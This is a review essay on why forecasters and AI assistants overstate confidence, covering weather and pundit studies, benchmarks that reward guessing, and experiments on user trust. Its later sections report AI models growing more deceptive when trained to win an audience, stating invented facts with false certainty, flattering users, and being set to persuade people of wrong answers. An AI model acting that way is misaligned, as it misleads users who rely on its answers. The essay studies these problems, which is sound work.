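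A forecaster who overstates the chance of rain, saying 20% when the truth is 5.5%, is underconfident that the day will be dry, not overconfident in the usual sense. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or higher will usually carry it needlessly on such a day, but is less likely to get wet without one. Viewers may forgive this error more readily than the opposite one, and many may never notice it, since people don't expect rain after hearing "20%".

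In its long-range forecasts, the channel came closer to claiming knowledge it lacked. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, so viewers saw far more forecasts that seemed to lean towards rain than forecasts that seemed undecided. Forecasts at that range were generally no better than stating the average frequency of rain every day. Bickel and Kim attribute them to the computer guidance, because the channel's staff rarely changed anything more than six days ahead.

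*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compared The Weather Channel and another company with the official alternative, the US National Weather Service, using almost 13 million forecasts of the chance of rain for 734 places between 2008 and 2010. In most cases The Weather Channel's forecasts added no skill to the official ones. The official forecasts were also biased, averaging 3 to 5 percentage points below the actual frequency of rain. Part of this bias may come from the service's website, which usually left out chances of 10% or less, so the researchers had to count blanks as zero.

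The commercial forecasts seem to have improved. The Weather Channel's day-ahead forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 3.4 points in the first set of data and about 1.8 points in the second. But the two sets cover different places, and overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average. The change may also have had a cause other than competition for viewers, since the first team had worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists and hoped its findings would help the channel improve.

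The audience gave little sign of objecting. Between the two papers, monthly users of the channel's website rose from over 20 million to over 41 million, though internet use was growing anyway. Viewers who wanted to switch would also have had trouble choosing a better source. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) examined about a year of forecasts from the official service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and found no clear best source. Viewers might then reasonably choose by convenience or by how much they like the presenter.

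### Tournaments and betting markets

Forecasting tournaments exist to score predictions. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran one in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a particular leader leaving office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It rated its members by Brier score and each year moved the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". The superforecasters generally kept their lead the next year, which luck alone would not explain, although working with other strong forecasters also helped them.

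In this setting false certainty hurt a forecaster's score, and a lively manner could not make up for it, because the organisers rewarded only accuracy. Every question counted, so no one could become a superforecaster through one famous success. But the forecasters had volunteered to be scored, and membership of an elite team was a small reward compared with a television contract, so an overconfident pundit with a large audience had little reason to enter.

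*Forecasting with Social Media* cites earlier research in which prediction markets, where traders bet money on outcomes, forecast sport better than tipsters did. An overconfident trader loses money to people with better judgement, even if no observer notices the overconfidence. When a tipster sells an overconfident prediction, the customers who bet on it bear the loss.

### Why some markets correct and others do not

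The table compares these markets. What buyers want besides accuracy is partly a judgement, because most of the research did not ask them.

| Market | When the outcome is known | Who keeps score | What else buyers may want | What a good record brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports pundits | Within days | Few people | Entertainment | Slightly more followers |
| Political experts | Often after years, and open to dispute | Almost nobody | A clear story | No sign of more fame |
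| Investment influencers | Within weeks, with much luck | Almost nobody | Entertainment, optimism | Fewer followers, if anything |
| Stock analysts | Within a year | Employers, large investors | Sales and banking business | Better jobs |
| Financial advisers | Often after years | Employers, regulators | Reassurance | A lower risk of dismissal |
| Commercial weather forecasts | Within a day or so | Researchers, few viewers | Convenience, early warning | No visible gain in audience |
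| Forecasting tournaments | By a set date | Organisers | Nothing | Higher standing |

Fast, clear outcomes were not enough to correct forecasters. Baseball and rain have the fastest and clearest outcomes in the table, yet accuracy did little for baseball pundits' popularity, and rain forecasts stayed miscalibrated despite a new outcome every day. Stock analysts wait up to a year for an outcome but face real consequences, because somebody with power over their careers looks at many forecasts together, whereas viewers of rain forecasts experience one wet or dry afternoon at a time.

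Tracking forecasters' accuracy also works only to the extent that the people doing it want accurate forecasts. Stock analysts are the clearest example, because their profession and the kind of forecast they make stay the same while their employers' interests change. Errors harmed analysts less during the boom and when they covered shares that their own employer had helped to issue, even though employers could have read the same records throughout.

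Someone may also screen advisors before buyers see them. Kakhbod and colleagues compare StockTwits, where anyone can post, with Seeking Alpha, which has editors, and with professional analysts. They cite earlier estimates that about 56% of Seeking Alpha authors and about 94% of professional analysts could correctly predict returns. The figures for the three groups come from different methods, and one earlier comparison found that StockTwits users did better than Seeking Alpha users. Still, a reader who cannot judge individual records may gain more from an editor who turns away poor advisors than from access to everyone's past predictions. Kakhbod and colleagues also favour publishing and tracking quality, but they tested those measures only in model simulations.

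These studies cover many markets, but only some include a measure of confidence. Tetlock and the weather researchers used stated probabilities, and Smith and Wooten used the strength of a verb. The research on analysts and influencers measured accuracy, optimism or activity, while Denrell and Fang measured how extreme a forecast was. Analysts lost good jobs for being wrong, but nobody recorded whether those who had sounded certain lost them sooner than those who had admitted doubt, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. To test this outside the laboratory, researchers would need several years of data on advisors who state probabilities and have paying customers. Tournament forecasters have no customers, and pundits, who have many, seldom state probabilities.

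## How advisors and AI developers decide how much confidence to show

Buyers who punish overconfidence will get more honest confidence figures only if advisors respond by claiming less confidence, or if buyers can switch to candid advisors. Experiments suggest that human advisors respond poorly to such punishment. AI developers are much better able to notice what users punish, but they also have their own reasons to keep an assistant confident.

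### Advisors whose clients punished overconfidence

Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* tested two possible explanations for overconfident advice. A common one is that advisors have learned what clients like, in which case they should become more modest when clients start to punish overconfidence. The other is that advisors exaggerate their confidence whenever they want to look competent, however clients respond.

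In his first experiment, 216 people recruited online predicted whether each of ten shares would end above or below a given price. They stated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%, and then learned the result. Half worked in private. The others were advisors, who also learned after each round whether a less informed partner had paid to see their prediction. Each sale earned the advisor a ticket in a $50 raffle.

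The partner was really an algorithm that Van Zant had based on the choices of 101 earlier participants. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. After that, confidence made no difference if the previous prediction had been correct, but if it had been wrong, each point lowered the odds of the next sale by 5%. Other things being equal, the odds of a sale after a wrong prediction were little more than a third as high for an advisor who had claimed 90% confidence as for one who had claimed 70%.

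In the tenth round, advisors were still more overconfident than the people working in private. Those working in private became less overconfident after a wrong prediction and advisors did not, but the evidence for this difference was weak.

Participants claimed 81% confidence on average but were right 53% of the time, a gap of 28 points. Being an advisor added only about three points of overconfidence, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the overconfidence therefore existed without a client to impress, and would have remained even if punishment had stopped advisors from exaggerating for clients.

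The advisors also had little chance to learn that overconfidence lost them sales. They made a sale in about three of the first nine rounds, and lowering their confidence by 14 points would have raised the chance of the next sale by only 11%. Van Zant found that they stayed overconfident even when their own results showed a fairly strong link between overconfidence and lost sales. Only 16 advisors saw the strongest link, too few to show whether punishing overconfidence more harshly would have reduced it. Outside the laboratory, the lesson is usually harder to learn, because results may take months and a client who has lost faith in an advisor may claim to be short of money.

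### Why the advisors exaggerated

Van Zant's next experiments count against two possible explanations: that the advisors had persuaded themselves they knew more than they did, and that they thought a confident answer would be more useful.

In the second study, 362 people gave advice on five shares and then judged the same shares in private, where a version of the Brier score rewarded them for honest estimates. Some stated the chance that "I can accurately tell you" whether a share would be above a certain price. Others stated the chance that it would be above or below that price. Only participants given the first wording, which drew attention to their own ability, claimed more confidence as advisors than in private. They lowered their estimates when they were rewarded for honesty, so they had not come to believe their own exaggerations.

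The third experiment kept the wording about ability but gave some of its 220 participants no reward for being hired. Those participants stopped exaggerating, although a wish to be helpful would have applied with or without the reward. In the fourth, 360 participants estimated the weights of people in photographs, giving ranges they were supposed to be 90% sure were right. The ranges contained the true weight 61% of the time. Participants gave narrower ranges in public than in private only when seeming expert could earn them a bonus.

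Van Zant then asked 100 professionals in fields such as accounting, consulting and law to recall two occasions when someone had asked for their advice. Of the 94 whose answers he analysed, 37% admitted showing more confidence than they knew was justified when their job, pay or a client's business depended on seeming expert, compared with 16% when nothing like that was at stake. Both figures depend on people's memory and willingness to confess, although he rewarded honest answers with larger donations to charity.

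Van Zant recommends that clients ask how likely an outcome is rather than how confident the advisor is. Advisors also have a reason to prefer to state likelihoods, since advisors who did so got better ratings in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

### Competing for first place

A forecaster may also exaggerate to beat a rival. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) examines forecasters whose score rewards honest probabilities, as Brier's does, but who also want to do better than someone else. It shows that they should typically push their figures towards 0% or 100%.

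For example, suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 70% chance of rain. If one says 70% and the other says 71%, the second gets the better score whenever it rains, and so wins 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens the second forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.0001. But the first forecaster can work this out too and say 72%. Larger exaggerations worsen the expected score more, and a claim of 100% would worsen it by 0.09. Forecasters therefore have some reason to hold back if they care about their scores, but not if they care only about winning.

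These forecasters look overconfident, although their private beliefs may be well calibrated. A client who knows that a forecaster says 90% when they believe 70% can convert the 90% back to 70%, and Lichtendahl and Winkler showed that a client who adjusts correctly can stay well calibrated. But the client must know how much each forecaster exaggerates, and adjustment fails once everyone claims 100%, as it did for the driver who asked Anna and Ben. Lichtendahl and Winkler designed scoring rules, based on sharing business between forecasters, under which forecasters again do best by reporting honestly.

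### When admitting ignorance looks like incompetence

Nobody can answer some questions, such as what the exact price of oil will be in five years. A good expert knows this and should say so, but an incompetent expert answering honestly would also say "I don't know." Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, modelled experts who care about their reputation and found that even good experts are reluctant to admit ignorance, including when clients can check whether predictions come true.

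Experts can be tempted to bluff even when clients check their predictions, as a simplified example shows. Suppose half of all experts are competent and half of all questions are answerable. Competent experts can answer every answerable question and recognize the others, while incompetent experts can do neither. If everyone is honest, incompetent experts always say "I don't know" and competent ones say it half the time, so a client who hears it will think there is a one in three chance that the expert is competent. Now suppose a competent expert guesses at an unanswerable question instead, with an even chance of being right. A correct guess will make the expert look competent and a wrong one incompetent, so guessing raises the client's estimate from one in three to one in two on average.

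Backus and Little propose checking whether the question was answerable. If the client learns from other specialists that nobody could have known the answer, an expert who gave one looks like a bluffer. In the example, a competent expert who admitted ignorance has a reputation of one in two, and one who bluffed has a reputation of zero. An incompetent expert may still gamble on an answer, because they cannot tell which questions are answerable. This check is hard to apply to a consultant, but someone testing an AI assistant can include questions they know have no answer.

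### How training sets an assistant's confidence

An assistant has no career to protect, but its training can produce the same behaviour. A developer first trains a base model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) says these documents are mostly written with authority and rarely express doubt.

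The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers. These examples cannot easily teach candour, because whether "I don't know" is the right reply depends on what the model has already learned. An example that doesn't match what the model has learned trains it either to say "I don't know" when it could answer correctly or to present guesses as facts.

In a further stage, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjusts the assistant to score higher with it. If raters tend to choose confident wording when they cannot tell which answer is right, the reward model will learn to score that wording higher. The assistant will learn to use it on questions no rater has checked.

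The evidence that assistants become overconfident during these later stages is stronger than the evidence that raters cause it. Yona and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023, on models now several generations old, in which base models were well calibrated and lost some of that calibration in later training. They also cite work from 2025 that found the trained models significantly more overconfident, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' 2026 results are consistent with this. But the usual training methods also push a model towards its single most likely answer, which could make it overconfident even if raters did not prefer confident answers.

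More recent results are mixed. Yona and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were better at expressing their confidence. Other studies found that this extra reasoning often led models to give more false answers and abstain less.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compete on benchmarks, standard tests whose results appear in public rankings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that these tests encourage models to state plausible falsehoods because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

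Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one model responds "I don't know", while the other guesses with a 25% chance of being right each time, and on average gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed before answering pays | Candid model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 60 | 70 |
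| 1 | More than 50% | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | More than 75% | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | More than 90% | 60 | −200 |

The tester deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake so that answering improves a model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*. If the model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.) In the example, a penalty of just over a third of a point would make the expected score from guessing negative.

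Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. A separate honesty test would not help much, because a developer who did well on it would still score lower on the others. Kalai and colleagues therefore want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the instructions, as some human exams have done.

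"Why Language Models Hallucinate" contrasts guessing with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test could get rid of that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests.

This argument explains why assistants answer when they should abstain, but less well why they sound sure. If a grader checks only the final answer, "probably 1987" scores the same as "1987", so a developer can't raise the score by training the assistant to drop "probably".

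Models also sometimes behave as if mistakes were penalized. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Google's open model Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%, even without being given a threshold. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, it acted as if a wrong answer lost it about 0.63 points. It also abstained more often when the researchers set a higher threshold. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday in May 2025 and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

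### What it costs a developer to admit doubt

A developer might accept a lower ranking in exchange for fewer false answers, but a model that declines to answer more often also withholds right answers. Its confidence can accurately reflect that about a quarter of its answers are wrong without identifying which ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, whose confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as is typical in published results. Reducing the error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of its correct answers, or about 39 of the 75 it would get right out of 100 questions. In the results they plot from SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual questions, most leading models rarely decline to answer.

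They propose instead that the assistant answer with a degree of doubt that matches its internal uncertainty. If it would give a different answer when asked again, it should say it is unsure.

A commercial objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which may be one reason training on human ratings produces them. Constant hedging can slow people down and look like incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual claims, not creative work, where invention is welcome. They add that an assistant can express doubt about one date or one line of code without weakening the rest of the reply.

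This reply reduces the disadvantage of hedging, but Yona and colleagues offer no data on what users choose. An answer that flags one date as uncertain may still look worse than a rival's answer that flags none, at least until the date turns out to be wrong.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority chose.

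The table gives the results of a second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's reasons. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the original model, minus 50%. Another AI system judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
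|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became less deceptive while winning more of the audience. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful.

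Some of the largest relative increases started from low rates. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but the judge still detected none in more than 95% of the posts. In sales, the headline figures of a 6.3% gain and a 14% rise in deception come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played everyone in the simulated audience. El and Zou checked one case with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. They did not report a similar check for elections or social media. The simulated audience also saw only the messages, without the facts behind them, and never learned which claims were false. Like the participants without feedback in Sah and colleagues' second study, it therefore could not penalize inaccuracy.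 The experiment shows what may happen when a developer trains a model on first impressions, but it measured deception rather than stated confidence.

### How quickly each kind of seller can adapt

Van Zant's advisors may have gone on exaggerating partly because they could learn so little from ten rounds with one partner. Suppose speaking more modestly raised the share of clients who return from 33% to 37%. By the standards used earlier for track records, an advisor would need to try each way of speaking on about 1,760 clients to detect the difference. Few human advisors see that many clients even over several years. A developer with millions of users can show each version of an assistant to a random group and may have a result within days.

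The developer can also test the assistant on thousands of questions with known answers and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. A human advisor would need years of resolved forecasts to learn as much about their own calibration. The developer can then change how much confidence the assistant shows to every user with one update, whereas a profession has to persuade or replace its members one at a time.

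This speed will help users only if the developer measures the right thing. Users who rate an answer immediately have usually not yet discovered any mistakes, as in the first round of Van Zant's experiment, when every extra point of confidence helped the advisor. The number of subscribers who remain after a year also reflects those who left because the assistant misled them. Training on immediate ratings could therefore quickly make an assistant more overconfident, while training on long-term use could make it better calibrated, provided that users notice its mistakes. However, immediate ratings are easier to collect and to connect to a particular answer.

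Better measurement may also fail to change a developer's incentives. A developer may know how often its assistant guesses and still let it guess, because the candid model in the benchmark example scores ten points lower. Van Zant's advisors might have earned more by being modest, but until the tests change, a developer that is modest when its competitors are not can fall in the rankings.

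## Whether people reward confidence in AI assistants as they do in human advisors

Developers can respond quickly to what users reward, but this will make assistants overconfident only if users reward confidence. Researchers have measured people's reactions to AI assistants in four ways:

- trust, or how reliable people say an assistant is;
- reliance, or whether they act on its answers;
- stated preference, or which assistant or style of answer they say they like;
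- paid or repeated choice, or which assistant they spend money on or use again.

People's trust doesn't always predict what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

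### Confident wording and reliance

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how AI models word their answers and how people respond to the wording. They put about 7,500 multiple-choice questions to three models in each of five languages, and told the models to include a phrase showing how sure they were. When OpenAI's GPT-4o used a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure it is", it was wrong 15% of the time (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 were wrong in 39% and 49% of such cases, and were no more accurate when they sounded sure than when they hedged. All three models date from 2024, so these error rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

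The researchers then gave bilingual people difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati. Participants saw only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies often enough to risk accepting many wrong answers. Hedges made them more careful, but less so in Japanese than in English. Most of the phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese were hedges, which is also normal among Japanese speakers. People who hear "I think" all the time may stop treating it as a warning, so hedges might lose their effect in English too if an assistant hedged every answer.

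Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on answers that express no level of confidence than on strongly worded ones. An assistant can therefore get users to rely on it more by answering "South Tarawa" than "It's definitely South Tarawa", and if the answer is wrong, users can't point to an explicit claim of certainty. Gaertig and Simmons's sports fans, by contrast, rated flat predictions lower than predictions that gave a probability, but those predictions were about games that had not yet been played.

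In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared confident AI answers with answers that began "I'm not sure, but…", as a hesitant human advisor's might. People had less confidence in the hedged answers and followed them less often. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that the hedge reduced reliance on wrong answers, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that it did not improve accuracy. Both findings could be true if the hedge also led people to reject right answers.

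Poelitz and colleagues tested when a hedge is useful. Their 210 participants viewed recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and an AI chose one to place. Most participants could not see the chosen piece, so they had to judge whether it was right from the AI's message. Those who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. When the messages also included a precise description of each piece and a hedge on the wrong placements, participants accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

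The hedges worked so well because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. When they added hedges according to the model's uncertainty, which barely predicted its mistakes, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. Honest hedges may therefore do little for users unless they fall on the wrong answers. Otherwise, users have to put up with the hedging and have no reason to prefer the assistant that hedges.

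### The missing test of choice

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which assistant people used. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let users choose between a confident assistant and a calibrated one, so Price and Stone's experiment with financial advisors still has no close counterpart for AI.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) came closest by creating both a calibrated assistant and an overconfident one. Both stated confidence levels between 50% and 95%, but only the calibrated assistant was right as often as it claimed. The researchers' formula implies that it would be right about 72.5% of the time and the overconfident one about 65%. People did not choose between the two, and even if they had, a preference for the calibrated assistant might have been a preference for its higher accuracy.

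Research on trust does not settle whether people reward confidence in AI assistants. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a confident tone increased trust even in wrong answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* cites an experiment in which people reported more trust and satisfaction, and performed better, when an AI expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty than when it expressed too little or too much confidence. The second result suggests that an assistant can express moderate doubt without putting users off, but people who trust an assistant more in an experiment may not choose it over a rival.

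*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) shows why researchers should observe which advisors people choose for new tasks. Participants could choose among three AI advisors. One matched their values only in its decisions, one only in its reasons, and one in both. After reading examples of advice, participants chose the advisor that shared only their reasons about 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decisions. This gap almost disappeared when they chose advisors for new tasks. Similarly, someone who likes a confident sample answer might choose a different assistant for important work.

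### Assistants with a good or bad record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount an unreliable assistant. In the first three of four experiments, American students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

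The assistant ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it to defend a given answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always defended the right answer, a mixed one did so twice and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer. The table shows how often students adopted the assistant's answer in that conversation.

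| Experiment | Student's view before the last conversation | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful assistant | Mixed assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The third experiment gives the strongest evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. For the last question, they chose one that students had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so following the assistant meant giving up a correct answer. With feedback, students followed the assistant that had always been right far more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the inaccurate assistant slightly more often, but chance could explain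 that difference. Sah and colleagues likewise found that accuracy affected reliance on human advisors only when participants had feedback.

The 67% also shows how a good record can mislead. Students who had seen the assistant get four answers right then accepted its wrong answer to a question they had been almost certain about. An assistant that is right 90% of the time will get its first four answers right about two-thirds of the time, so many new users could soon be in the same position.

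Students without feedback could sometimes recognize false answers. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of the true answers it defended and 48% of the false ones. But rejecting false answers did not make them warier of the assistant. The calibration hypothesis requires buyers both to spot a mistake and to think less of the advisor who made it.

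Students sometimes followed an assistant even when they thought less of it. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, yet 61% of them adopted its last answer, when about 40% would have switched by chance. Someone who is unsure of an answer may prefer doubtful advice to none. In a market, such a user might complain about an assistant but keep using it.

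The experiments varied the assistants' accuracy but not their confidence. Every assistant argued as persuasively as it could, so the results can't show whether users would punish a confident assistant more than a candid one for the same mistake. In the third experiment, some students had no conversation and saw only a one-line message stating, with no expression of doubt, that a particular answer was correct. The message persuaded 17% of them on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had conversations. This suggests that the assistants owed much of their influence to their arguments, not just to sounding certain.

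Students who claimed expertise in a subject were initially more accurate but no better at resisting the assistant. Those who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade. Price and Stone found some evidence of the opposite among students choosing financial advisors, perhaps because those students saw only probabilities and had no arguments to evaluate.

These figures probably overstate how easily an assistant can change people's minds about something important. Jones and colleagues didn't pay participants for right answers, and conversations in the first experiment averaged little more than a minute. But the feedback was immediate and beyond dispute, and four mistakes in a row are much easier to notice than the occasional mistakes of a good assistant.

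### Comparing AI and human advisors

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as an advisor. Human advisors received the same instructions to persuade as GPT-5, and everyone got feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI advisors 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65%. These figures measure persuasion, but participants also rated the AI advisors as more reliable and likeable.

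The AI advisors had this advantage before participants had seen their record. When the advisor disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. GPT-5's later success depended heavily on its record. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of participants after four right answers but only 55% after a mixed record. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that chance could explain.

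Track records might therefore correct the market for AI assistants better than they correct human advice markets, if users see the results. But the human advisors in this study were poor substitutes for professionals. The researchers assigned them positions to defend on subjects they often didn't understand, and some supported a true answer with invented facts. A participant who hears the right answer with a bad explanation has little reason to trust the next answer. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisors'.

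Participants in the experiment followed their advisors about equally often whether they took them for people or machines, so it does not show that people favour advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers called both the humans and GPT-5 "an advisor". Of the participants who talked to GPT-5, 94% realized that it was an AI, while those with human advisors could only guess what theirs were. GPT-5's influence seems to have come more from what it wrote than from being an AI.

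Participants' reliance on AI advisors usually started high and fell after mistakes, while a good record raised it only modestly, if at all. This resembles the presumption of calibration in the research on witnesses. For a developer, it means that users give a new assistant much of their trust before it has shown that it is reliable, and that a candid rival may not stand out until users notice the first assistant's mistakes.

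### Flattery and repeated use

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked people whether they wanted to use the same chatbot again, which is closer to a customer's decision. They varied the chatbot's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users and support their views, rather than its confidence. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first consulted either an ordinary chatbot or one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic.

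The ordinary chatbot already favoured the participant's side. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and the gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic version. After each decision, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would use it again for a later decision, with an incentive to answer truthfully. They found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, but that difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

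The researchers also sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. If users and competition pushed steadily towards flattery, as many people fear, models should have become more flattering over time.

Participants may have valued the ordinary chatbot because it still told them things they had not considered. On average, it moved them away from their initial leaning, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further toward what they already favoured. It also made their decisions somewhat more accurate on questions with right answers. The more sycophantic version left people about as divided as people who decided alone.

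These results are only indirect evidence about confidence. A sycophantic assistant tells users that they are right, while an overconfident one overstates how likely its own answer is to be right. An assistant can do one without the other, by agreeing hesitantly or by contradicting the user with complete assurance. Users can see flattery in a single reply, but they can recognize overconfidence only by comparing many claims with outcomes. People who tire of flattery may therefore keep choosing overconfident assistants because they have not noticed the overconfidence.

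Still, flattery and confidence are both ways of pleasing users without giving better advice, and users who get no feedback can take agreement as a sign of accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding therefore weakens the argument that developers will always gain by giving people more of what pleases them. Users may already get about as much flattery as they want, and the same might be true of confidence, but the finding doesn't mean that they would prefer less of either.

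*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found stronger support for the fear that users' preferences encourage flattery. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two that the researchers had trained on earlier users' preferences. This training had also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Because several traits changed at once, people may have preferred these models for reasons other than flattery. *PRISM-X* therefore shows how a developer could increase flattery without meaning to, but Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which changed flattery more directly, is better evidence on whether users want more of it.

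Flattery may also affect reliance differently than repeated use does. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, assistants that flattered the participant in their first message had about two and a half times the odds of winning the argument. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the wins. Maier and colleagues' participants rated chatbots as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human advisors, so recognizing flattery does not necessarily destroy trust.

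### Assistants that say they cannot answer

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 AI replies to general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Some replies were correct and others contained invented facts. Depending on the group, the AI also refused to answer some questions, either rarely or often, with or without giving a reason.

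Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. This goes beyond the confidence heuristic, because they preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate. If a developer trained an assistant on such ratings, the assistant would score higher by making up a plausible answer than by refusing.

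Briefly explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, made occasional refusals more acceptable but did not help when refusals were frequent. Even with explanations, participants whose AI rarely refused were slightly less satisfied on average than those whose AI never refused. They also judged the answers it did give to be no more accurate than those from an AI that answered everything. People in the research on forecasters had taken varying confidence as a sign of expertise, but participants here may have seen a refusal simply as a failure to do the job.

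People who dislike unresolved questions gave lower ratings to the systems that refused to answer, and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users most likely to stop using a cautious assistant may therefore be those who would benefit most from its caution.

These ratings measured stated preferences on questions the researchers chose, and participants lost nothing by accepting a false answer. Someone asking about the dose of a medicine might value a refusal more. Nahar and colleagues also tested only refusals that gave a short reason or none, while earlier research they cite found that people responded better to refusals that offered more information or directed them elsewhere.

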